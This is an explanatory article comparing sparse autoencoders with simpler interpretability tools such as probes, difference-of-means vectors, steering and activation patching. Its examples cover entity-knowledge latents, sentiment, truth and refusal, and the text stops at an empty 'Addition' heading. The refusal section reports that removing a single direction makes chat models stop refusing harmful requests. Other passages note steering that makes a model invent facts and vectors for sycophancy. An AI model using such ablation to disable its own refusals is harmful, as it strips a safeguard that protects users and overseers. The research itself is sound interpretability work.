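# Reproducing sparse-dictionary findings with simpler methods

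## Sparse dictionaries and the simpler methods they are compared with

A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions learned from a neural network's internal states, so that a few of them are enough to describe any one state. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour from its internal workings, value these dictionaries because nobody has to name the directions in advance. Training produces thousands or millions of candidate concepts, which researchers then search for interesting ones. Several well-known findings about language models came from such searches. One is that a model represents a rhyme word before it writes the line ending in that word. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported another, the misaligned persona latents, which are internal units tied to a harmful character.

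Some findings made with sparse dictionaries can be reproduced with much simpler tools, such as a linear classifier, the difference between two averages, a well-chosen prompt or a text search. These tools need few resources, but a researcher has to specify what to look for. Reproducing a finding with one of them therefore doesn't show that researchers would have made the finding without the dictionary.

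### Activations, directions and mixed neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer then computes new lists from the earlier ones. These lists are called activations. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, which is why researchers talk about directions.

Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token. Both modules add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the arithmetic. Leaving normalisation aside, the residual stream after layer L is

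h(L) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(L) + MLP(L)]

where h(0) represents the input and the other terms are the outputs of the modules. Since everything enters by addition, a researcher can add a vector of their own to the stream, or swap one activation for another, and let the rest of the network run on from there.

Reading an activation one neuron (one number) at a time works badly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that the same neuron is strongly active for unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. On this view, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. But Barez and colleagues point out that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing a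 request need not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

### How a sparse dictionary finds directions

The most common sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rebuilds an activation from a few active units out of many. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, an encoder turns the activation x into a longer list z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂:

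z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses "latent" instead of the older "feature" to distinguish the learned unit from any concept the model itself may represent.

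Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the active latents, so a larger λ gives sparser latents but a less accurate reconstruction. This penalty also has the unwanted effect of shrinking every activation towards zero. Gao and colleagues therefore drop the penalty and use a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Lieberum and colleagues instead give each latent its own threshold and penalise the number of latents that exceed their thresholds.

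These formulas contain no term for concepts. Researchers hope that sparse codes will tend to line up with concepts anyway, because a large body of text involves a great many concepts while any one sentence involves only a few. The reconstructions also lose some information. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE, the model's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

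Three relatives of the SAE come up often:

- A transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda introduced, takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output through a wider, sparsely active layer.
- A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has latents that take their input from the residual stream at one layer and help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, which makes it useful for tracing circuits, the chains of steps that lead to an output.
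- A crosscoder is an SAE trained on activations joined together from several layers, or from several models.

To label a newly trained latent, researchers collect texts on which it is active and texts on which it is not, and ask a language model what distinguishes the first group. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) then test the explanation by giving it to the model with a shuffled list of texts and scoring how well the model picks out those that activate the latent. A label can score well on such a test and still be misleading. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every use of "stop" earned a high score. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent that identified Italian subjects almost perfectly, although its label was "names of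 researchers and scientific authors". A finding credited to a dictionary therefore also depends on the person who noticed the latent and checked what it represented.

### The targeted methods

A targeted method starts from a named concept. The most familiar is the linear probe, and its usual form is logistic regression. Given an activation x and a label y, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, the probe estimates

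p = σ(w·x + b), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

and training chooses the direction w and the constant b to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, using the activation at the last token of each text and between 2 and 1,024 examples. Adding probes built on SAE latents to the ordinary ones brought no consistent gain, even when examples were scarce. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activation. It does not show that the model uses it.

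Simpler still is the difference-of-means vector, which needs no training at all:

v = (mean of x over examples with the concept) − (mean of x over examples without it)

Causal claims need an intervention. Steering adds a vector to the activation while the model runs,

x′ = x + αv

where α sets the strength, and the researcher watches whether the output changes as expected. The vector v can be a difference of means or the weights of a probe. It can equally be the direction of a latent, so steering by itself does not belong to either camp.

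Activation patching compares two runs. The researcher runs the model on prompt A and stores the activation at some layer and token, then runs it on prompt B with the stored activation in place of B's own:

effect = P(answer to A | B with x_B replaced by x_A) − P(answer to A | B)

A large effect means that the replaced activation contains the information that determines which of the two answers the model gives. The researcher can find where to patch by trying every layer and token, but must still choose the prompts.

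Two methods need no activations. Prompting means asking the model a question, or giving it a situation, and having a person or another model read the response. Text search means counting words or short phrases in the training data or the outputs and comparing the counts between groups. Both are serious competitors to SAEs. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), a paper that defends SAEs, reports that prompting was among four baselines that detected concepts better than an SAE did in a test by Wu and colleagues on 500 concepts. It also reports that prompting beat SAE-based steering at getting a concept into a model's answer. The paper adds that keyword counts are limited by what keywords can express. They will miss a theme that has no characteristic vocabulary.

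### One direction, reached twice

A toy model with three neurons illustrates the input to each method. The model represents four concepts by these directions: French (1, 1, 1), cooking (1, −1, −1), law (−1, 1, −1) and sport (−1, −1, 1). English is the absence of French. The activation for a sentence is the sum of the directions of the concepts in it.

| Sentence | Activation | Active concepts |
|---|---|---|
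| French, on cooking | (2, 0, 0) | French, cooking |
| French, on law | (0, 2, 0) | French, law |
| French, on sport | (0, 0, 2) | French, sport |
| English, on cooking | (1, −1, −1) | cooking |
| English, on law | (−1, 1, −1) | law |
| English, on sport | (−1, −1, 1) | sport |

No single neuron identifies French. The first neuron has a value of 1 for the English sentence on cooking and 0 for the French sentence on law, so no cut-off separates the French sentences from the English ones. The other two neurons fail in the same way.

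The problem is easy with labels. The French activations average (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) and the English ones average (−1/3, −1/3, −1/3), so their difference is the French direction, (1, 1, 1). Adding it to the activation for the English sentence on law gives (0, 2, 0), the activation for the French sentence on law. A probe with w = (1, 1, 1) and b = −0.5 scores every French sentence at 1.5 and every English one at −1.5. One French-English pair would have been enough here, provided both sentences were on the same topic. Subtracting English law from French cooking gives (3, −1, 1), which mixes language and topic.

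Now take the labels away and fit an SAE with four latents, at most two of them active at once. The following encoder, with the four concept directions as the columns of D, rebuilds all six activations without error:

French latent = ReLU((x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 1)/3)

cooking latent = ReLU((2x₁ − x₂ − x₃)/4)

The law and sport latents follow the same pattern as the cooking latent, with x₂ and x₃ respectively in the leading place. The French latent equals 1 on the three French sentences and 0 on the others, and its direction is again (1, 1, 1). Someone then has to read those three sentences to see what they share.

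Another solution, an SAE with an "English" latent at (−1, −1, −1) and topic latents at (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), does equally well under the TopK rule. Language lies along the same line in both solutions, but the language latent here stands for the opposite concept, so a researcher looking for "French" in the list of labels would not find it.

The labelled method needed six sentences, six labels and a person who had already thought to test for language, while the dictionary needed only the sentences. To find the direction for French, the dictionary also had to account for cooking, law and sport, so it gave the researcher three directions they hadn't asked for. Real dictionaries are so large because they have to account for many other features in the same way.

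### What each route costs

Google DeepMind has published unusually full accounts of the compute and storage used to train SAEs on its open Gemma models. For the Gemma Scope suite, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs on 4 to 16 billion tokens each, stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. Google DeepMind (2024) also reported that the suite used about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, one of the models under study. The successor suite, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), required about 110 petabytes of storage and involved training over a trillion parameters.

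CLTs are even harder to train. McDougall and colleagues explain that in a straightforward implementation, both compute and parameters grow with the square of the number of layers. They trained CLTs for only the two smallest of their five models. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also links the scarcity of CLTs to the difficulty of training them at scale.

Sparse dictionaries vary widely in scale. In the language-model experiments of *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), training one SAE took about 24 hours on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At the other end of the range, the SAE that produced the misaligned persona latents has 2.1 million latents and was trained on about 136 billion tokens.

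Training a probe takes far fewer tokens than training an SAE. The largest training sets that Kantamneni and colleagues used had 1,024 texts of at most 1,024 tokens each. That is about a million tokens at most, roughly 1/4,000 of the number used to train the smallest Gemma Scope SAEs. Most of the effort goes into labelling the examples, which must be repeated for each new concept.

A sparse dictionary needs to be trained only once. Ameisen and colleagues defend their CLTs on this ground, arguing that many later studies can benefit from the large initial effort. Often somebody else has already trained the dictionary, as with the SAEs that Kantamneni and colleagues downloaded and tested. For a model with a public suite of dictionaries, looking up a latent may well take less work than assembling a labelled dataset. The comparison is very different for a new or proprietary model, because someone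 must train the dictionary first.

Both calculations leave out the work of finding out which concept to test. Peng and colleagues base their defence of SAEs on this omission. They argue that probing and steering start with a known concept, while the aim of discovery is to find one. Needing a few hundred examples per concept is reasonable when there is one concept to test, but much less so when the right concept is somewhere among ten thousand.

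Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE latent that appeared to respond to ungrammatical sentences. Where it disagreed with the labels in CoLA, an established dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English, the labels often looked wrong. The researchers later found that an ordinary logistic probe also flagged bad labels, although the latent did considerably better on the mislabelled sentences. The probe was the simpler tool, but they had first discovered the problem through the latent. This leaves open whether reproducing a finding with a simpler method shows that researchers never needed the dictionary.

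## Stating the finding so that a re-derivation can succeed or fail

Whether the grammar probe reproduced the SAE's result depends on how the result is stated. The probe reproduced the finding that CoLA contains wrong labels. If the result is that the model has a direction that correctly separates the mislabelled sentences, the probe did worse than the latent. The probe contributed nothing to the idea that CoLA's labels should be checked in the first place.

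Most published findings combine several claims in this way. A researcher who separates the claims before running a comparison can't decide afterwards that the finding was whichever one their method happened to match.

### Five parts of a finding

A finding about a model's internals usually has five parts: the question the researchers asked, the concept they named, its location in the model (layer and token position), its causal role, and how widely the result holds. A re-derivation, an attempt to reach the same finding without a sparse dictionary, can succeed on some parts and fail on others.

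| Part | What a re-derivation must produce | What it may start with | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | An answer to the same question about the model | The question itself, if the original researchers also began with it | An answer to a neighbouring question |
| Concept | A measurement that separates the same groups of inputs | Labels, if the original researchers had them | Separation no better than a trivial cue gives, such as how famous a name is |
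| Place | The layers and token positions that carry the concept | Any position the original took from earlier work | Success only somewhere else, for instance after the model has answered |
| Causal role | A change of similar size in the same behaviour | The behaviour to measure, and some prompts for tuning the strength | No more effect than a random direction has, or an effect one way where the original claimed both |
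| Breadth | The same result on the models and kinds of input in the original | One model and one kind of input for development | Success only on the development case |

Most disagreements are about what information a re-derivation may start with. A fair rule is that it may use whatever the original researchers had before they used the dictionary. If they already had labelled examples, a probe may be trained on them too. If the dictionary suggested the concept, the concept is part of the finding, and researchers who start from it have the advantage of knowing what to look for. For instance, asking whether a model plans its rhymes already reveals most of the rhyme-planning result.

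### Six outcomes

A comparison can end in six ways:

- Known before the dictionary: somebody had already published the claim without using a sparse dictionary.
- Matched with the answer in hand: a simpler method reaches the claim, but the researchers took the concept or the place from the published finding.
- Matched without the answer: a simpler method reaches the claim from the same starting information that the original researchers had.
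- Partly matched: a simpler method reaches a weaker or narrower version.
- Not matched: a simpler method fails after a fair attempt, with suitable data and more than one layer tried.
- Original finding weakened: the comparison shows that the dictionary-based claim was itself too strong.

These grades apply to each part of a finding separately, so the concept may have been known before the dictionary even if later tests weakened the claim about its causal role. An untested part gets no grade, which is different from "not matched". Only "known before the dictionary" and "matched without the answer" are good evidence that researchers could have done without the dictionary. A match made by someone who already knew the answer doesn't settle whether they could have.

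### The latents for known and unknown entities

When asked who directed a film, language models sometimes invent a name and sometimes reply that they don't have the information. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal signal behind the difference. They took about 7,500 to 10,900 each of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, and had Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete statements about them. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They later repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B.

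Next they ran the Gemma Scope SAEs on the last token of each entity's name and gave every latent a separation score. For unknown entities the score is

s = (share of unknown entities on which the latent is active) − (share of known entities on which it is active)

and the score for known entities has the opposite sign. They calculated s for each of the four entity types and ranked the latents by their lowest score, so that a latent for unknown songs alone could not win. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best latents were in the middle layers. One was active on names such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", the other on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

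Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the latents simply respond to words the model finds hard to predict, which are more common in obscure names. They compared the latents' activity with the predicted probability of each token in a large sample of web text, and no correlation exceeded 0.07. They also tried the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent was active on 53% of these and the known-entity latent on 6%. In Llama, the figures were 76% and 13%. The signal is real, but the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, missed nearly half of the songs.

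The SAEs were trained on the base model, and the researchers used the latents' directions to steer the chat version. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and added the unknown-entity direction at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction. Gemma 2 2B then refused almost every time, for all four entity types. As a control, they steered with ten random latents at the same strength. When they instead removed the unknown-entity direction from everything the model writes to its residual stream, refusals fell sharply.

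Steering towards hallucination worked less well. The known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama, but it did make Gemma invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to discuss. All these effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama than in the 2B model.

The steering was also strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the residual-stream vector. In one example, the response depended on the strength. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, Gemma 2 2B answered "Berlin" without steering and declined to answer at strengths from 200 to 400. At 500, which is within the range the researchers used, it described him as a professional soccer player.

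Finally, the paper proposed a mechanism. Certain attention heads carry facts from the entity's name to the end of the prompt, and steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced their attention to the name. Across the later heads as a whole, the reduction was significantly larger than with a random latent in 9 of 10 comparisons for Gemma 2 2B and all 10 for Llama, but only 1 of 10 for Gemma 2 9B.

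Ferrando and colleagues had already sorted the entities into two groups, and they took the token position from earlier work on how models recall facts. The SAEs supplied only a list of candidate directions, a narrower role than in an open-ended search. A probe given the same labels and token position therefore has no unfair advantage.

### What earlier and later classifiers had found

The question dates back to at least 2022, when Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict whether they could answer a given question. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained a new output on the model to predict the share that were correct. They call this output P(IK), the probability that "I know". On unseen trivia questions, the largest model scored an AUROC of 0.864. AUROC is the chance that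 a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. With the same training, the score dropped to 0.606 on a story-completion test.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measures only how hard a question is for any model by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different data. On questions that only A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On questions that only B answered correctly, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. Some of the signal is therefore specific to the model, though not much.

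This work addresses the question but provides little evidence about where the signal is. The researchers fine-tuned the whole model along with the new output, so this training could have created the signal their classifier reads.

*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) came much closer, five months before the SAE paper. Its probe, KEEN, leaves the model unchanged. It takes the activation at the last token of an entity's name, averages it over three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model, and predicts what share of questions about that entity the model will answer correctly. The predictions correlated with the true share at 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the model. For the popularity of the entity's Wikipedia page, the correlation was at most 0.32. KEEN's score also fell as the model hedged on more questions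 about the entity.

So both the concept and the token position were known before the dictionary work, and Ferrando and colleagues cite the KEEN result. They sharpened the concept by finding a single latent that separates known from unknown entities across four types, and they searched every layer, whereas KEEN used a fixed group of layers. A probe could plausibly match both additions. Their causal result was mostly new. KEEN's link with hedging is a correlation, whereas Ferrando and colleagues made a model refuse to answer, and occasionally make things up, by changing one direction.

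Linear probes matched the classification again in a later paper, *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025), which used the same two Gemma models and almost the same entity types, with football in place of basketball. The probes and SAE latents showed a similar pattern across layers, and the rest of the study used probes because they are easier to scale. The probes' AUROC on test data was about 0.90 in both models.

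But Tamoyan and colleagues deliberately changed the concept. They labelled individual facts instead of entities, because 1,865 of their 3,669 entities were neither completely known nor completely forgotten. They also read the last token of the prompt, which comes after both the name and the relation in question (the director, say). On the scale, this is a partial match made with the original result already known. They tested neither the original position nor the steering.

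Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, moved further from the SAE paper, although three of them had also worked on it. Their probes flag made-up names, dates and citations while a model is writing a long answer. A language model with web search supplied the labels, and a human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. On Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports linear-probe scores between 0.83 and 0.96 on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

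These probes are probably more useful for catching hallucinations, but they don't re-derive the SAE finding, because they are applied to entities the model has just written, while the SAE latents respond to entities the user has asked about.

### The causal claim under a stricter test

Ferrando and colleagues showed that the unknown-entity direction can control refusal. The claim that the model ordinarily uses this direction to decide whether to answer goes further. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested that claim on the same two latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

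They paired each question about an unknown entity with a matched question about a known one. Then they took the latent's value from the unknown question and wrote it into the run on the known question, which is activation patching applied to a single latent. They measured the result as a fraction of the natural difference in abstention, meaning how often the model gives no substantive answer:

ρ = [A(known, value from unknown) − A(known, own value)] / [A(unknown) − A(known)]

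Here A is the average abstention rate. Suppose a model abstains on 10% of known questions and 60% of unknown ones, and the borrowed value raises the rate on known questions to 15%. Then ρ = 5/50 = 0.1, so the latent reproduces a tenth of the difference. Steering the same latent hard enough could still push abstention to 100%.

Che and Li reproduced the separation of known from unknown entities and the strong steering effect. But at natural values, each latent transferred only a small fraction of the difference. Abstention rose only when they pushed the unknown-entity latent beyond its range on ordinary inputs. A separately fitted refusal direction worked at natural values, so the test could detect an effect.

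The same tests on difference-of-means vectors for known against unknown entities gave mixed results. In Llama 3.1 8B, writing in the value from an unknown entity had a strong effect, but writing in the value from a known entity did little to stop the model abstaining. In Gemma, writing in the known-entity value worked better than writing in the unknown-entity value. The simpler vector therefore reproduced part of the causal claim, and a different part in each model.

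The grade for the causal role is therefore "original finding weakened", at least for the claim that Gemma relies on these two latents. The claim of control stands. Che and Li add that a weak result doesn't rule out other causal roles for a latent. Their vector tests also don't show whether a difference of means could match the original steering, because they used natural values and the original used much larger ones.

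There is least evidence for how broadly the finding holds. The classification holds across many models and several types of entity, with and without a dictionary. But steering was weaker in two of the three original models. Che and Li also cite a replication on a Qwen model in which steering a single latent did not improve calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy).

### Mistakes in judging a match

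The easiest mistake is to match only the classification accuracy, because that is the number a probe produces. But a good score at one token position is weak evidence about causes. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares what a probe implies about individual latents with the estimated effect of removing them. The probe, which read only the final token, often implied little or no change for latents whose removal mattered, almost always because those latents were never active at that token. Where the two agreed on the direction of the change, the probe overstated its size by a median factor of roughly 7.5 to 11.

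Changing the model is harder to spot. The P(IK) classifier did so openly, by fine-tuning the whole model. Obeso and colleagues report an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for their linear probe, but the higher figure comes from a version that adds small trainable parts to the model's own layers. Using a more powerful classifier causes a similar problem. The probes in *Features as Rewards* (2026) include a small transformer, which can compute things that the original activations don't contain in linear form, so its success wouldn't establish that a linear direction exists.

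Swapping one model for another can also mislead. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), a study involving the Polish Bielik models, reports that steering suppresses abstention as easily as it induces it. In Gemma and Llama, the known-entity latent barely suppressed abstention or failed to. The Bielik result can't make up for the weak suppression result in Gemma.

The remaining mistake is to test a weaker claim than the original. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) shows that recognising a name is different from knowing facts about it. Activations separated well-known entities from real but obscure ones almost perfectly, with scores of 0.96 to 1.00. Yet under strict marking, the smallest model answered fully correctly for none of 42 well-known athletes, and the largest for 19. Ferrando and colleagues required two correct attributes before they called an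 entity known, so a probe trained to separate famous names from made-up ones would test an easier distinction, however high its accuracy.

A steering test can be too easy to pass in the same way, since a method that only adds refusals has reproduced only the half of the result that worked best. A full attempt at the Gemma result would fit one difference-of-means vector to all four entity types at the last token of the name. It would then steer the chat model with that vector at the original strengths, count the refusals it adds and removes, and compare both counts with those from random directions.

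## Checking whether labelled methods had found it first

The grade "known before the dictionary" takes the least work to award, because it requires reading rather than experiments, but it is easy to get wrong. A researcher who searches only for the words on a latent's label will miss earlier work that used other words, and a paper with the same word in its title may be about a different concept.

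### How to run the check

The first step is to list the names the concept has gone by. Someone searching for "known entities" would probably have missed both P(IK) and KEEN, which measure much the same thing. The list should also include opposites. When Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the best single latent for deciding whether a historical figure was male, they found one that is active on references to women.

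The search should then cover probing and steering papers. For older concepts, it should go back to work on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represented words before modern language models. It should date each work by its first public version, even if that was a blog post, since a conference may publish the same work a year later.

If both results concern the same layer of the same model, the researcher can compare the directions themselves by cosine similarity:

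cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, −1 means they are opposite, and 0 means they have no overlap. Two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. But if a researcher compares one probe with all 32,768 latents of a dictionary, the best match would reach about 0.15 even if the latents were random directions. Refitting the probe on shuffled labels and repeating the whole search gives a safer baseline, because real activations are not spread evenly over all directions.

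Two directions with a high cosine similarity can still affect the model differently, so the last step is a causal test. The researcher steers or patches with each direction, on the same prompts and at matched strengths, and compares how far the output moves. Past work on sentiment shows why this test is necessary.

### Sentiment

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older type of language model, to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon reviews. They then fitted a logistic classifier for sentiment to its 4,096 units, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A cut-off on the one unit that stood out classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. When they fixed this unit at 1 or −1, the network wrote mostly favourable or unfavourable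 reviews, respectively.

As with a sparse dictionary, training used no labels, and the researchers used labels afterwards to find the interesting unit. They were lucky that sentiment lay on a single neuron, because superposition usually prevents this.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction instead, in GPT-2 and Pythia transformers of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They used short template reviews ("I thought this movie was…") and fitted a direction in five ways:

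- the difference of means
- a logistic probe
- the line between two clusters
- the first principal component, which is the direction of greatest variation
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns whichever direction has the largest effect when patched

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosines between these directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. None exceeded 0.024 with a random direction.

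For the causal test, they patched only the part of an activation that lies along the unit-length direction u, taking it from a text B of the opposite sentiment:

x′ = x + [(x_B − x)·u] u

In Pythia 1.4B, the DAS direction flipped 53.5% of the model's predictions on real film reviews, compared with 17.4% for the difference of means and 0.6% for a random direction. In GPT-2 small, the DAS and difference-of-means directions have a cosine similarity of 0.87. These figures come from different models, so they can't be matched exactly, but they are a good reason to check more than cosine similarity.

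Tigges and colleagues also found, without setting out to, that the models collect sentiment at commas, full stops and names, which carry none of their own. Removing the sentiment direction reduced the model's above-chance accuracy on the film reviews by 76%, and removing it only at commas reduced that accuracy by 36%. Patching led them to the finding without a dictionary, so targeted methods can still produce unexpected results even though they need a starting concept.

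It is still unclear whether one direction is enough. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with pairs of texts that describe the same event but differ in sentiment and in how the writer uses it.

### Truth, space and time

In December 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method takes a yes-or-no question and presents it to the model twice, once answered "yes" and once "no". A probe gives each version a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋, and training minimises

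[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to sum to 1, and the second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Across six models and ten datasets, the probe was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers. The method needs no labels, but it is still targeted because the researchers built its inputs around truth and falsehood.

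Marks and Tegmark followed in October 2023 with *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of LLaMA models. One of their datasets had about 1,500 statements placing a city in a country. They subtracted the mean activation for false statements from the mean for true ones. Adding the resulting vector to the activations made the model treat false statements as true, and subtracting it made the model treat true statements as false.

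The same month, Gurnee and Tegmark published *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They used linear regression to predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activation at the last token of its name. For places around the world, the regression on Llama 2 70B explained about 91% of the variance. Similar regressions recovered the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines.

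### Sycophancy, other traits and refusal

In *Representation Engineering*, also from October 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues extended the approach to many traits, including honesty, morality, power-seeking and several emotions. They prompted models with contrasting instructions, subtracted the activations pair by pair, and took the first principal component of the differences. On TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions, answers read off such a direction scored about 18 percentage points higher than the models' ordinary answers.

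For sycophancy, the clearest precedent is *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues released in December 2023. They wrote pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differ only in the final answer letter, where one letter stands for the sycophantic choice. The steering vector is the average difference in activations at that letter. They built such vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, and used them to raise or lower each behaviour in the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. The persona vectors of 2025 belong to the same line of work.

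Refusal has a closer finish. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues took the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests, scaled it to unit length to get r, and removed it from the residual stream at every layer and token:

x′ = x − (x·r) r

The models then stopped refusing most harmful requests. When the researchers added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests. Both effects held in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. The researchers posted the finding on a forum in late April 2024 and released the paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in June. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's large SAE study, appeared after the post but before the paper, so going by the paper's date would give the wrong order.

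### The latents of May 2024

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper was the first to show interpretable latents at this scale in a commercial model, and it reports latents for many of the concepts above.

| Concept | Earlier result without a dictionary | Latent reported in May 2024 | How close the concepts are |
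|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | 2016, in word embeddings | Awareness of gender bias in professions | Discussion of bias, as opposed to bias itself |
| Truth | December 2022 and October 2023 | Openness and honesty | Honest conduct, as opposed to the truth of a statement |
| Space | October 2023 | Particular cities, states and landmarks | Separate places, as opposed to coordinates |
| Sycophancy | December 2023 | Sycophantic praise | Flattery, as opposed to agreeing with the user |
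| Refusal | December 2023 and April 2024 | Harmful content | A reason to refuse, as opposed to refusing |
| Internal conflict | None that Templeton and colleagues cite | Conflicts and dilemmas | Dictionary first |

Labelled methods came first for every concept except internal conflict, but they never found quite the same thing as the sparse dictionary. For example, the harmful-content latent is active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft and violence, and it had the largest estimated effect on the word "cannot" when a user asked how to make methamphetamine. It could well contribute to the refusal direction without being that direction. There is no published cosine between the two to check this, because Arditi and colleagues worked on other models.

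Someone studying the dictionary might have missed the earlier result about geographic space. They could read thousands of latents for individual cities without suspecting that a linear map recovers a city's longitude from its activation.

The internal-conflict latent is the strongest candidate for a discovery. Templeton and colleagues asked the model to forget a word, and the model said it had, although a transformer cannot do this. Among the latents active just before the answer, they noticed this one, which responds to dilemmas. When they fixed it at twice its maximum observed value, the model produced the "forgotten" word and explained that it couldn't really forget. They say they might not have predicted this latent. But raising the honesty latent also produced a truthful answer, and researchers already had the concept of honesty.

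Most of the other latents came from a more directed search. The team mainly wrote prompts about a concept of interest and looked at which latents were active, often using contrasting prompts to screen out irrelevant latents. To find the latent for insecure code, they fitted a linear classifier to latent activity on labelled examples. So the researchers usually supplied the question and the concept, as they do with a probe.

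The dictionary gave Templeton and colleagues a good direction from very few examples. They tested this on seven concepts where steering with a latent had worked. For each concept, they computed a difference of means from the same one or two positive and negative prompts that had been enough to find the latent. The simpler vectors steered about as well for gender bias and agreement, but failed for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine. They tuned the strengths by hand and judged the outputs by eye, and they accept that the simpler vectors might do as well or better with more examples. For sycophancy, Rimsky and colleagues had already built a working vector from a larger set of pairs, though in a different model.

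Templeton and colleagues' best argument for unlabelled methods comes from work on the board game Othello. Li and colleagues trained a model on sequences of moves and probed it for black and white pieces. Nanda later found that these wrong labels had obscured a simple, linear representation of the board, in which pieces belong either to the player to move or to the opponent. A dictionary would not have started from the black-and-white assumption. But Nanda corrected that assumption without a dictionary, and when Robert Aizi tried SAEs on an Othello model in 2024, he reported that they recovered only 9 of 180 board-state features.

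### Addition

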